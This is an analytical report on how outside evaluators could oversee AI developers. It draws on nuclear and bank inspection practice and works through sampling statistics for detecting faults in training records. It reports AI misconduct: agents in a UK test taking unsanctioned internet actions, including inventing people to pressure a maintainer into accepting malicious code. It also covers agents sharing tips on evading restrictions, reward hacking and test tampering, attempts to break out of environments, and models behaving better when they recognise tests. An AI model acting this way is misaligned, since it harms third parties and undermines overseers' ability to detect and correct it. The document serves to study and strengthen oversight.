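The staff's proposals, dated 6 February 2026, were the largest changes to the programme since it began. They responded to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to become more efficient, and to President Trump's executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. The commissioners approved the proposals on 25 March, in a memorandum published as the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

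Together with the 2025 changes and changes to security inspections, the revisions reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. If the whole cut applies to the figure of 2,012 hours, about 1,250 remain. Each plant will still have its two residents, so checking only whether inspectors are on site would not reveal the reduction.

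The largest cuts are to specialist inspections. Citing an internal document, Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, reported that NRC staff wanted to cut emergency preparedness inspections by 56%, security by 48%, radiation protection by 38% and reactor safety by 30%. A single annual 175-hour engineering inspection by two or three people replaces the four-year cycle. The resident inspectors' programme also shrinks by a net 232 hours, which the NRC wants them to spend helping with specialist inspections and filling gaps elsewhere.

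The commissioners approved the security changes separately in April. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading the security drills at plants by 2028. The companies will run the drills instead, and NRC inspectors will observe.

The staff's main argument for the cuts is that plants have become safer. Events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the programme's first five years. The shutdown figures are fairly persuasive, because a shutdown is obvious whether or not an inspector is looking. But they don't show how much inspection contributed to the improvement, and the staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many hours an effective assessment requires.

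The agency also argues that some inspections produce few findings. Nilsen reports that Jeremy Groom, the agency's acting director of reactor regulation, told staff in a video that the mature programmes "don't yield a lot of findings". This argument is weaker, because the number of findings also falls when inspectors do less inspecting. The NRC's count of its least serious findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. An NRC employee told Nilsen that the cuts probably wouldn't lead to another major accident but could cause inspectors to miss things.

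The agency has also been losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He said that those leaving were the most experienced. Their loss matters because the inspection programme increasingly relies on a few inspectors to notice what deserves a closer look.

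### Dedicated teams at large banks

A large American bank usually belongs to a holding company. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding company, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises the national bank inside it, so one banking group may have a dedicated team from each agency. The Federal Reserve must rely on the OCC's examination reports as far as possible, which avoids repeating the OCC's work.

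*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes how the New York Fed's teams worked in 2014. Its staffing figures are old, so they are a better guide to how the teams divided their work than to how large such teams are now.

Each of the largest firms had a team of 9 to 21 people, 13 on average. An average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or faulty financial models, worked alongside them. A senior officer led the team and met with the firm's chief executive and board. Financial analysts followed the firm's earnings and capital and dealt with its chief financial officer. Other members each followed a line of business or studied how the firm governed itself. Team members had to move to another assignment at least every five years, with some exceptions.

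The New York Fed calls the everyday part of this work "continuous monitoring". The teams received daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on the firm's business, risks and internal controls. They could ask for any other report the firm produced, and they had access to its internal reporting systems. They struggled to assess this much material in detail, so much of their work was looking for changes and new developments.

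Meetings helped examiners interpret the reports. Some meetings had a fixed agenda, while others let managers explain recent events. An examiner might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Examiners often asked several people the same question, because inconsistent answers could point to a problem.

If something worried the team, it could look more closely in two ways. "Enhanced continuous monitoring" meant extra meetings, special requests for data and perhaps tests of a few transactions. A formal examination could involve the same work, but it began with a letter to the bank and a written statement of scope, and ended with a report. Teams often preferred enhanced monitoring because it was quicker. A practical advantage of an examination was that managers officially set aside staff time for it.

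An annual plan determined where most of this effort went. The team identified the bank's main risks, then decided which subjects to monitor and which to examine in depth. It left some time free for surprises and did not show the plan to the bank. About half of the team's work concerned the bank it was assigned to, and the other half went to projects that compared several firms, such as the yearly review of whether large banks had enough capital.

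Eisenbach and colleagues also report that staff working on the largest firms spent about 60% of their hours on routine monitoring and miscellaneous activities, some of which were not supervision. Deeper work took up the remaining 40% or so, with 16% going to cross-firm programmes, 13% to examinations of single firms and 11% to enhanced monitoring.

Most of these teams used to work inside the banks, spending about 90% of their hours on site in the decade before 2014. By 2014 the share had dropped to about 55% because the New York Fed was moving them back to its own offices. They could now reach the banks' systems remotely, and the New York Fed wanted them to share information with one another and remain independent. The monitoring continued, which supports Bennett's view that residence is optional in finance.

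Monitoring was continuous, but firms were often slow to correct the problems it found. Between January 2011 and November 2014, supervisors sent the largest firms in the New York district about 1,340 "matters requiring attention", the mildest kind of demand that a firm fix a problem. By the end of that period, firms had resolved about half of them, taking an average of 1.4 years, and the rest had been open for an average of 1.7 years. Some fixes, such as rebuilding a bank's risk controls, must have been slow work. But an AI developer could train, release and replace a model in less time than a bank typically took to resolve one of these matters.

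### Broad monitoring and a few deep reviews

Both agencies monitor a wide range of activity lightly and use what they learn to choose a few subjects for close study. In the earlier formula, daily routines keep *K*/*H* high, so inspectors know about most of what matters. Neither agency tries to bring *R*/*K*, the share of known matters that inspectors review, close to 100%. The monitoring is continuous, but inspectors do the deeper work separately, often months apart.

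This can still count as continuous oversight, as defined earlier, if the monitoring picks up a problem early and someone has time to pursue it. A resident who sees a leak rate rising on Monday can start a formal inspection that day. Her presence does not help if the warning sign is missing from the logs or she mistakes it for something harmless. Serious failures have occurred at plants with residents on site.

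The arrangement also depends on inspectors knowing what normal operation looks like. NRC staff observed that plant owners now tend to preserve a plant's existing design, although the rules let them make many changes without prior approval. An inspector can therefore learn a plant over several years, and most of what she has learned will still be true. Banks change faster, but regulators require standard reports that allow comparisons between firms and over time. An AI developer may change its training environments every week, and evaluators do not yet have standard reports to compare.

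### What six people could read

The following calculation is an illustration of what a six-person team, like METR's at Anthropic or Apollo's at OpenAI, could do in a year. It assumes that each person works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks, which gives the team

6 × 40 × 48 = 11,520 hours.

That is more than five times the 2,012 hours of baseline inspection at a two-reactor site, though the NRC's figure excludes much of inspectors' working time. It is about a quarter of the time available to an average New York Fed team in 2014, including its risk specialists. The table shows what the six could do if they spent the whole year on one kind of task.

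| Task | Time for each | Number possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Skim one record of an agent's work | 10 minutes | About 69,000 |
| Review one change, as in the example of the altered grader | 2 days | 720 |
| An inspection the size of the NRC's new annual engineering inspection | 175 hours | About 66 |
| An inspection the size of the NRC's old comprehensive engineering inspection | 490 hours | About 23 |

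Even at 69,000 records a year, the team could not keep up with the AI agents at Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 of them were running at once. Looking at each agent for ten minutes would take 5,000 hours, or 43% of the team's year. The six evaluators would need almost 21 weeks, and by then the agents they had looked at first would have moved on to other work. In a single day they could look at 288 agents, or about 1%.

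Ten minutes is also optimistic, because an agent on a long task can produce far more text than anyone could read in that time, and harmful behaviour may take up only a few lines of it. Some problems would be hard to see in any single record. When OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to share tips on evading restrictions, a reader with one agent's record might have seen only an edit to a web page.

The team would have to divide its time. If it did so as the New York Fed's staff did in 2014, it would have about 4,600 hours for deeper work, enough for 26 inspections the size of the NRC's new engineering inspection, or about one every two weeks. That many thorough investigations of an AI developer in a year would be far more than any outsider has carried out so far, but would still leave most of the company's activity unexamined.

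### Whether free choice makes up for limited time

Evaluators who can choose freely what to read may not need to read everything. A company that cannot predict their choices has a reason to keep everything in order, and the evaluators can pursue anything that looks suspicious. One NRC commissioner praised the staff behind the 2026 cuts for finding ways to give limited inspection time to the inspectors who best understood each site's weaknesses.

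This is a good reply to the claim that six people are too few to be useful, but its strength depends on how freely they can choose what to examine. At OpenAI, METR can choose only within one training run. Even at Anthropic, where METR has much broader access, the company may be able to see what the evaluators are examining. Logging every file they open is a sensible security measure, but if the staff under examination can read the logs, they may learn what the evaluators suspect. The New York Fed avoided a similar problem by not sharing its annual plan with the bank.

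Evaluators also need to know which changes they could choose to review. They could borrow the NRC's method of comparing what inspectors find themselves with what the company has recorded. For example, an evaluator who heard about five changes in conversation could check whether all five were on the company's list. If two were missing, she would know not to rely on the list.

The hardest part is choosing what to inspect. NRC inspectors have risk models of each plant, which estimate how much the failure of a particular pump or valve would contribute to an accident. AI evaluators have nothing comparable and must rely largely on their own judgement. They would probably look first at the largest training runs and at incidents that had already caused alarm. An evaluator who always chose by apparent importance could miss every edit of a few lines to a grader, which is a reason to pick at least some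 records at random.

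## What a random sample can detect

An evaluator who picks records at random can calculate how likely she was to find a problem. If she picks records that look suspicious instead, she may well find more problems, but if she finds none, she can't calculate how many remain in the records she didn't read. A random sample would at least let her put an upper limit on that number.

The calculations below assume that the inspector's list of records is complete, that she recognises a bad record whenever she examines one, and that nobody can predict or influence which records she chooses. Real inspections rarely meet all three conditions, so the results are best cases.

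### The chance of finding at least one bad item

Suppose a list contains *N* items, *d* of them bad, and the evaluator draws *n* items at random without drawing any item twice. It is easiest to start with the chance that she misses every bad item. Her first item is clean with probability (*N* − *d*)/*N*. If it is, *N* − 1 items remain, of which *N* − *d* − 1 are clean, so her second is clean with probability (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Multiplying *n* fractions of this kind gives the chance that the whole sample is clean, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the detection probability:

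*P* = 1 − [(*N* − *d*)/*N* × (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *d* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)].

The hypergeometric model gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one dangerous change. Suppose the imaginary developer makes 200 relevant changes in a month and an inspector has time to review 12, drawn at random from the full list. If 4 of the 200 are dangerous, she has a 22% chance of reviewing at least one of them. If only 1 is dangerous, her chance is 6% (12/200), because the chance of reviewing a single dangerous change always equals the share of changes reviewed.

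A simpler formula works when the sample is a small part of the list. The chance that any one draw is bad then stays close to *p* = *d*/*N*, and

*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 4 dangerous changes in 200, this gives 21.5% instead of 22.1%. The estimate is slightly low because it ignores that each clean change she draws makes the next one slightly more likely to be dangerous.

The simpler formula does not include the size of the list. If the fault rate is the same, 300 rollouts from a training run of 100,000 are about as informative as 300 from a run of 100 million. This is why polling and quality control are affordable.

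Rearranging the formula gives the sample size for a chosen detection probability:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*)/ln(1 − *p*).

To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1 record in 10,000, the evaluator needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 records. It needs about 6,900 for a 50% chance and about 46,000 for a 99% chance. The six-person team described earlier would take almost 21 weeks to skim 30,000 records. The 288 records it could skim in a day would give it a 2.8% chance of finding the fault.

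The exact formula matters again for short lists. If one of only 10,000 records is bad, the evaluator needs to check 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. That is fewer than 30,000 but almost the whole list.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the evaluator examines *n* records and finds nothing wrong. She can then ask how high the fault rate could be before a clean sample would become surprising. If she counts anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising, the highest rate she can't rule out is the *p* for which

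(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: if *n* random items contain no faults, the fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In a manufacturing example from Process Excellence Network, a trade website, 300 units pass a vibration-table test without a failure, so the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

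"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of such samples would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that chance would also depend on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

A clean sample never shows that the rate is zero. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that a lot of factory goods can contain bad items even when a random sample from it contains none. If an AI developer's training run produced 10 million rollouts and 300 random ones showed no tampering with tests, as many as 100,000 rollouts could still contain tampering, enough for training to reinforce the habit. An evaluator who reports "we found no tampering" should therefore also report how many rollouts she read and how she chose them.

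### A real case with a known answer

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do before their public release. In July 2026 it set seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with 122 runs across the models. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 occasions, in 10 of the runs, when an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

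AISI found all of this without sampling. Its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, so we can work out what a sample would have found.

Suppose an evaluator had drawn 10 of the 122 runs at random. The exact formula, with *N* = 122, *d* = 10 and *n* = 10, gives a 59% chance that her sample would include at least one of the 10 affected runs. Her chance of drawing the run with the most serious behaviour would have been 10/122, or about 8%. She would have needed to draw 31 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one affected run, and 116 for a 95% chance of including the most serious one.

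The unsanctioned actions were also clustered. If the 19 actions had occurred in 19 separate runs, her sample of 10 would have had an 83% chance of including at least one. An evaluator who hears that a company found 19 problems in its records therefore needs to know how many records contained them before she can judge her chance of finding one.

Some prior knowledge would have helped her. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and 17 of the actions. The other 2 actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so 9 of the affected runs were from Mythos 5. If she had drawn all 10 runs from the 43, perhaps because Mythos 5 seemed the most capable of the seven models, she would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one affected run. Her chance of drawing the worst run would have risen to 23%, but she could not have found the Sol run. Dividing a list into groups and sampling more heavily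 from the riskier ones is often a good compromise between random and risk-based selection, as long as every group is sampled.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs. That is reassuring, but the rule of three again gives an upper bound on the rate, here about 7% (3/44). If those models took unsanctioned actions in 1 run in 20, a clean set of 44 would not be unusual.

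Using the rule in this way requires the runs to be independent, and some of AISI's weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. This lack of independence doesn't affect the 59%, which depends only on drawing the runs at random. But it makes any estimate of how often a model would misbehave in future less certain than it would be with the same number of independent runs.

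AISI has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). A random sample of that size would have a 98% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts.

### The nuclear safeguards formula

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator declares how many containers it holds and how much material is in each, and the inspectors measure a random sample. They begin by choosing *b*, the chance of missing a diversion that they are willing to accept. The sample size is then

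*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*)),

where *N* is the number of containers and *d* is the number that someone would have to empty to get the amount of material the inspectors are worried about.

Each bad item stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance that all *d* stay out is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula. The results below are for a list of 1,000 items and *b* = 0.05.

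| Bad items among 1,000 (*d*) | Items to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

The formula can give a slightly larger sample than necessary. Krieger and Burr compared it with an exact calculation for the IAEA in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* and found that the exact sample size was the same or up to three items smaller.

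One of the IAEA's examples is a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The plant has 12,000 containers of incoming material, each holding an average of 20 kg of uranium, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. Someone would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so the inspectors need to measure only 470 of the 12,000, about 4%.

This works because the inspectors can calculate *d* from the weight of the material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* states that the calculation assumes every container in a group holds the same amount and the diverter empties as few containers as possible. The second assumption is cautious because taking a little from many containers would create more bad items for the inspectors to find, though each would be harder to recognise.

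A diverter could also spread the theft across different kinds of container. The IAEA's manual works through this for the same plant, which has seven groups of items. The inspectors take a large enough sample from each group to detect the loss of the full 1,500 kg from that group alone. In one scenario, the diverter takes 600 kg from each of the two largest groups and the rest from three others. The inspectors have a 30% chance of missing the loss in each of the two largest groups and a 74% to 85% chance in each of the others. Their chance of missing it in all five groups is only 4.4%, which is within the 5% they had accepted.

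AI developers also have several kinds of record, such as rollouts, code changes and monitoring logs, and a problem that leaves traces in all of them is easier to find for the same reason. But nobody knows how many bad records it takes to cause serious harm. A weapon takes more than one container of low-enriched uranium, but a single edit to a grader might change how a model behaves. For harms of that kind *d* may be 1, and inspectors would then have to read almost every record to be confident of finding the bad one.

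### Shavit's proposal for checking training runs

Some violations of AI rules can't be small. A rule might, for example, require government approval for any training run above a certain amount of computation, and a very large run needs many specialised chips working for weeks or months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model, uses this fact to propose a system of inspections designed to let a government or an international body check compliance even if the developer is trying to hide a violation.

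The plan has four steps:

1. At random moments, the built-in software of each AI chip saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model but matches only those exact numbers.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and a series of checkpoints.
3. Governments follow chips from the factory to their owners, which gives inspectors a list to sample from.
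4. Inspectors draw chips at random, check them for tampering, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript that accounts for each one.

The sampling formula is the same as before, but *p* is now the chance that a drawn chip took part in the run multiplied by the chance that such a chip saved a fingerprint during it. Suppose a developer with 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips secretly trains a model the size of GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020) over a year. The training needs about 10 chips, or 1% of the developer's stock. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. Each draw therefore has about a 0.95% chance of finding evidence, and an inspector needs about 240 draws over the year for a 90% chance of detection (Shavit's table gives 243).

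The number of draws needed rises with the number of chips and falls with the size of the run. If the developer had 100,000 chips, finding the same run would take about 24,300 draws a year. Finding a run about 400 times larger among the same chips would take only 60.

A developer trying to evade these inspections could use fewer chips for longer. Each draw would then be less likely to hit one of them, but the inspectors would have more rounds in which to find one. Shavit calculated that stretching the run by a factor of up to 100 lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. A fingerprint from before a run crosses the permitted limit does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped the run at that point. The calculation therefore covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, though a regulator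 could set the limit lower to compensate.

Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to detect runs of about 10^25 arithmetic operations anywhere in the world. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The estimate assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and it would rise with the number and speed of the chips.

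Even when inspectors find a fingerprint, the developer could present a false transcript to account for it. Repeating the whole training run to check the transcript would be far too expensive, so Shavit proposed a second kind of sampling, adapted from a technique called proof-of-learning. The inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them with the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. They can't expect an exact match, because small differences in hardware make the result vary each time. Researchers had already shown that they could forge records that passed the original version of this test, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem.

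One remedy was to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts. Shavit noted that this doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data as it trains. That was a side issue in 2023, but METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns a reinforcement learning run.

### What later proposals changed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, only one of which relies on security features inside the chips. Two others use separate devices to intercept the data passing between chips or to measure things like power use. Some of these devices could be fitted to existing chips, which matters because Shavit's plan requires hardware features that many of the chips already sold lack. The remaining three layers depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews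 and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues thought that these three could be ready soonest, and that it would probably still be possible to get around both the chip features and the external devices until much more research was done.

Large runs may also become harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, and that distributed training lets them combine several small groups of chips. The paper concludes that it may be difficult to exempt even data centres with a few hundred chips from monitoring. A dangerous run would need fewer chips, so *p* in Shavit's formula would fall and the number of inspections would rise.

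The 2026 papers concentrated on checking the training record, and two of them specified when the random draw should take place. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training the model divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each. After each pass through the data, she publishes a fingerprint that commits her to all the checkpoints from that pass. The system then selects segments to check, using a random number that did not exist when she committed herself. She therefore can't predict which segments will be checked and do only those honestly. After the draw, she can delete the checkpoints that the system didn't select. In *OVIG* (2026), the draw also comes after the developer commits to the final model and the supporting evidence.

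An embedded evaluator could follow this order without cryptography. She would ask the developer for a fixed, dated list of the rollouts in a training run, then draw her sample using a random number that neither side controlled.

Committing first does not reduce the number of checks. The table above still applies: if 10 of a run's 1,000 segments are false, inspectors must repeat 259 segments to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, which takes about a quarter of the computation used to train the model. If only one segment is false, they must repeat 950 for the same chance.

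In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tried to reduce this burden by adding a check to every step that takes little computation. Their program records a fingerprint of the model's weights before and after each training update, which makes it hard to slip in an undeclared update between two recorded ones. It also repeats a random selection of updates in full. They showed mathematically that a false update must either show up in the fingerprint or alter many weights, which makes it easier for a full repetition to catch. They tested the program on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In a reference run at the top of that range, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The result is promising, but the leading developers' models are much larger, and Liu and Sharma designed the method mainly to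 make research papers more trustworthy. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the disguised software that signs the records.

These replay methods check whether a developer trained the model as it declared. A developer that declared the altered grader from the earlier example would pass, because the training would have followed the declaration. Someone would still have to read the grader's code and recognise the loophole.

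### Measuring common faults and deterring repeated ones

Random sampling is very good at estimating how often something common happens. Suppose an evaluator reads 400 random rollouts from a training run and finds that the model tampered with the tests in 20 of them. Her estimate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The margin would be almost the same for a run of a million rollouts or a billion. If she had picked 400 suspicious rollouts and found tampering in 200, she would have learned more about how the model tampers but almost nothing about how often it does so.

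These estimates are useful because developers make claims about frequency. A company might tell METR that fewer than 1% of the rollouts in a run exploited the grader. Six people could test that claim in a few days by reading a random sample of 300 rollouts. Finding no exploits would support the claim, while finding a handful would cast serious doubt on it. METR's agreement with OpenAI suits this kind of question well, and METR can repeat the sampling at later checkpoints to see whether exploits are becoming more common.

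Sampling also discourages people from breaking a rule repeatedly. Suppose evaluators review a random 5% of changes, and a team routinely skips a required safety test. The team has a 95% chance of escaping review the first time, but its chance of escaping every time falls below 5% by the 59th skipped test. A team that skips ten tests a month would probably be caught within two months and almost certainly within six.

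Manufacturers have long relied on this effect. A small firm may be unable to tell its suppliers how to run their factories, but *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that sampling each delivery gives suppliers a reason to improve, because returned goods cost them money. Shavit similarly assumed that AI developers would break a rule only if they could still appear to be following it. A 90% chance of discovery may be enough to deter such a developer, if discovery has consequences.

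## Why real inspections detect less than the formulas promise

A sampling formula gives the chance that an evaluator draws a bad record. She may draw one and see nothing wrong with it, and some bad records may be missing from the list she samples from.

### Records that look harmless

A reviewer's sensitivity, *s*, is the chance that she recognises a problem in a record she examines. If a share *p* of the records is bad, each one she draws has a probability of *ps* of being bad and of her noticing. The detection probability becomes

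*P* = 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

If the evaluator recognises a 1-in-10,000 fault only half the time (*s* = 0.5), she needs about 60,000 records for a 95% chance of finding it, instead of 30,000. If she reads only 30,000, her chance drops to 78%. The rule-of-three bound also rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*ns*), so after 300 clean records she can rule out only fault rates above 2%.

Reading more records makes up for low sensitivity only if the fault recurs. If the list contains one bad record, an inspector with 50% sensitivity who reads the whole list has a 50% chance of finding it. A second reviewer with the same sensitivity would raise that to 75% if the two made their mistakes independently. But if the record is bad because it contains a command that disables a test, and neither reviewer knows what the command does, both will miss it.

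Evaluators can estimate sensitivity by planting known bad records among ordinary ones. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, though with so few records the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The planted faults also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

Anthropic cited trials in which human and AI auditors worked out what was wrong with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives these trials little weight, because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. Success with them is weak evidence about the chance of catching something rare or subtle. METR also considered using its own collection of misbehaviour records to test Anthropic's monitors, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's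 researchers, because the behaviours in the collection didn't closely match those the monitors were meant to detect.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test record will look cleaner than it should. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Records that share their faults

The formulas treat every record as a separate piece of evidence, but records from the same training run often go wrong together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if two records from one run are no more alike than two from different runs, and 1 if they always agree. If an evaluator reads *m* records from each run, her *n* records tell her about as much about how common a fault is as

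*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose she reads 100 records from each of 30 runs and the correlation is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so her 3,000 records are worth about 144.

She would do far better to read 10 records from each of 300 runs, which would be worth about 1,070 independent records. Reading more from the same 30 runs would hardly help, because at this correlation a run is never worth more than 5 independent records, however many she reads.

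The formula applies to estimates of a rate and is only a rough guide to the chance of finding at least one fault, but that chance can also fall sharply when the records come from few runs. If a fault affects every record in 1% of runs and none in the others, 3,000 records from 3,000 different runs would almost certainly include a faulty one. If the 3,000 records came from only 30 runs, the chance would be 26%.

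Training environments can produce this pattern. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it reviewed them, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including rewards that models could exploit, broken tasks and wrong settings. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exploitable environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attack internal systems and alter its own reward.

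Thousands of rollouts from one faulty environment may repeat the same exploit, so an evaluator would learn more by first sampling environments and then sampling a few rollouts from each. If 10% of environments are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty environment.

### Faults that come and go

Suppose a fault lasts 10 days and the evaluator visits once, on a random date in a 90-day period. Her chance of visiting during the fault is 10/90, or about 11%. A second visit on another random date raises it to about 21%. She would have to visit every 10 days to be sure of being there during the fault, and she would still have to look in the right place to find it.

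Real faults can be shorter than that. ITmedia reports that in February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was exploiting its rewards during training, and undid three days of training. If the problem also lasted about three days, one random visit in 90 days would have had about a 3% chance of coinciding with it.

This is the best statistical argument for embedding, because a team on site every day will be there during any fault, however brief. An inspector who visits later can find the same fault if the company has kept full records, but by then the model may have finished training.

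### Records missing from the list

An evaluator cannot draw a record that is missing from her sampling frame, so a larger sample doesn't help her find it. The record may be missing because nobody logged the activity, because the system lies outside the agreed scope, or because whoever compiled the frame left it out by mistake.

Anthropic made such a mistake in 2026. It found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

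An evaluator who read all 141,000 transcripts perfectly still could not have found the fourth incident. The company found its own error because it had to prepare material for an outsider, a benefit of inspection that the formulas leave out.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training environments and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

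Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so a search that found one was probably more likely to find the others. And misbehaviour that stayed within Anthropic's own systems might have left no sign of internet access for the first scan to detect.

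A monitoring system can also leave gaps in the list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. An evaluator who relied on the cases the classifiers flagged would have seen none from those conversations, and she might have taken their absence as a good sign. The gap lasted eleven months, so even occasional visits would have overlapped with it, but to find it she would have needed a separate list of all conversations to compare with the classifiers' records.

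These failures compound. The simple formula gives an evaluator who reads 30,000 records a 95% chance of finding the fault in the earlier example. If her sensitivity is 0.5, the chance falls to 78%. If there is also only an 80% chance that her list covers the system where the fault occurs, it falls to 62%.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

If the company selects the evidence, an outsider may be unable to estimate how much is missing. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and the evidence METR could check varied widely across them.

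In the first, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR spent about two months on its review, mostly criticising a case that Anthropic had built from its own evidence, and agreed that the risk was low. METR also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's chain of thought would be misleading and that it had not withheld anything its researchers would consider essential to judging the model's dangerous capabilities.

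METR tried to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's. If one in ten of the relevant employees had known of an error, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have had a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and volunteers aren't a random sample.

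METR also received estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but could not directly verify them. The estimates mattered because Anthropic argued, in part, that the new model was not dramatically more capable than the previous one.

The process did correct one important answer. Because of an internal miscommunication, Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its readable reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

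Deliberate deception would have been harder to uncover. METR said at the time that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report and other materials. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would have improved the report in places.

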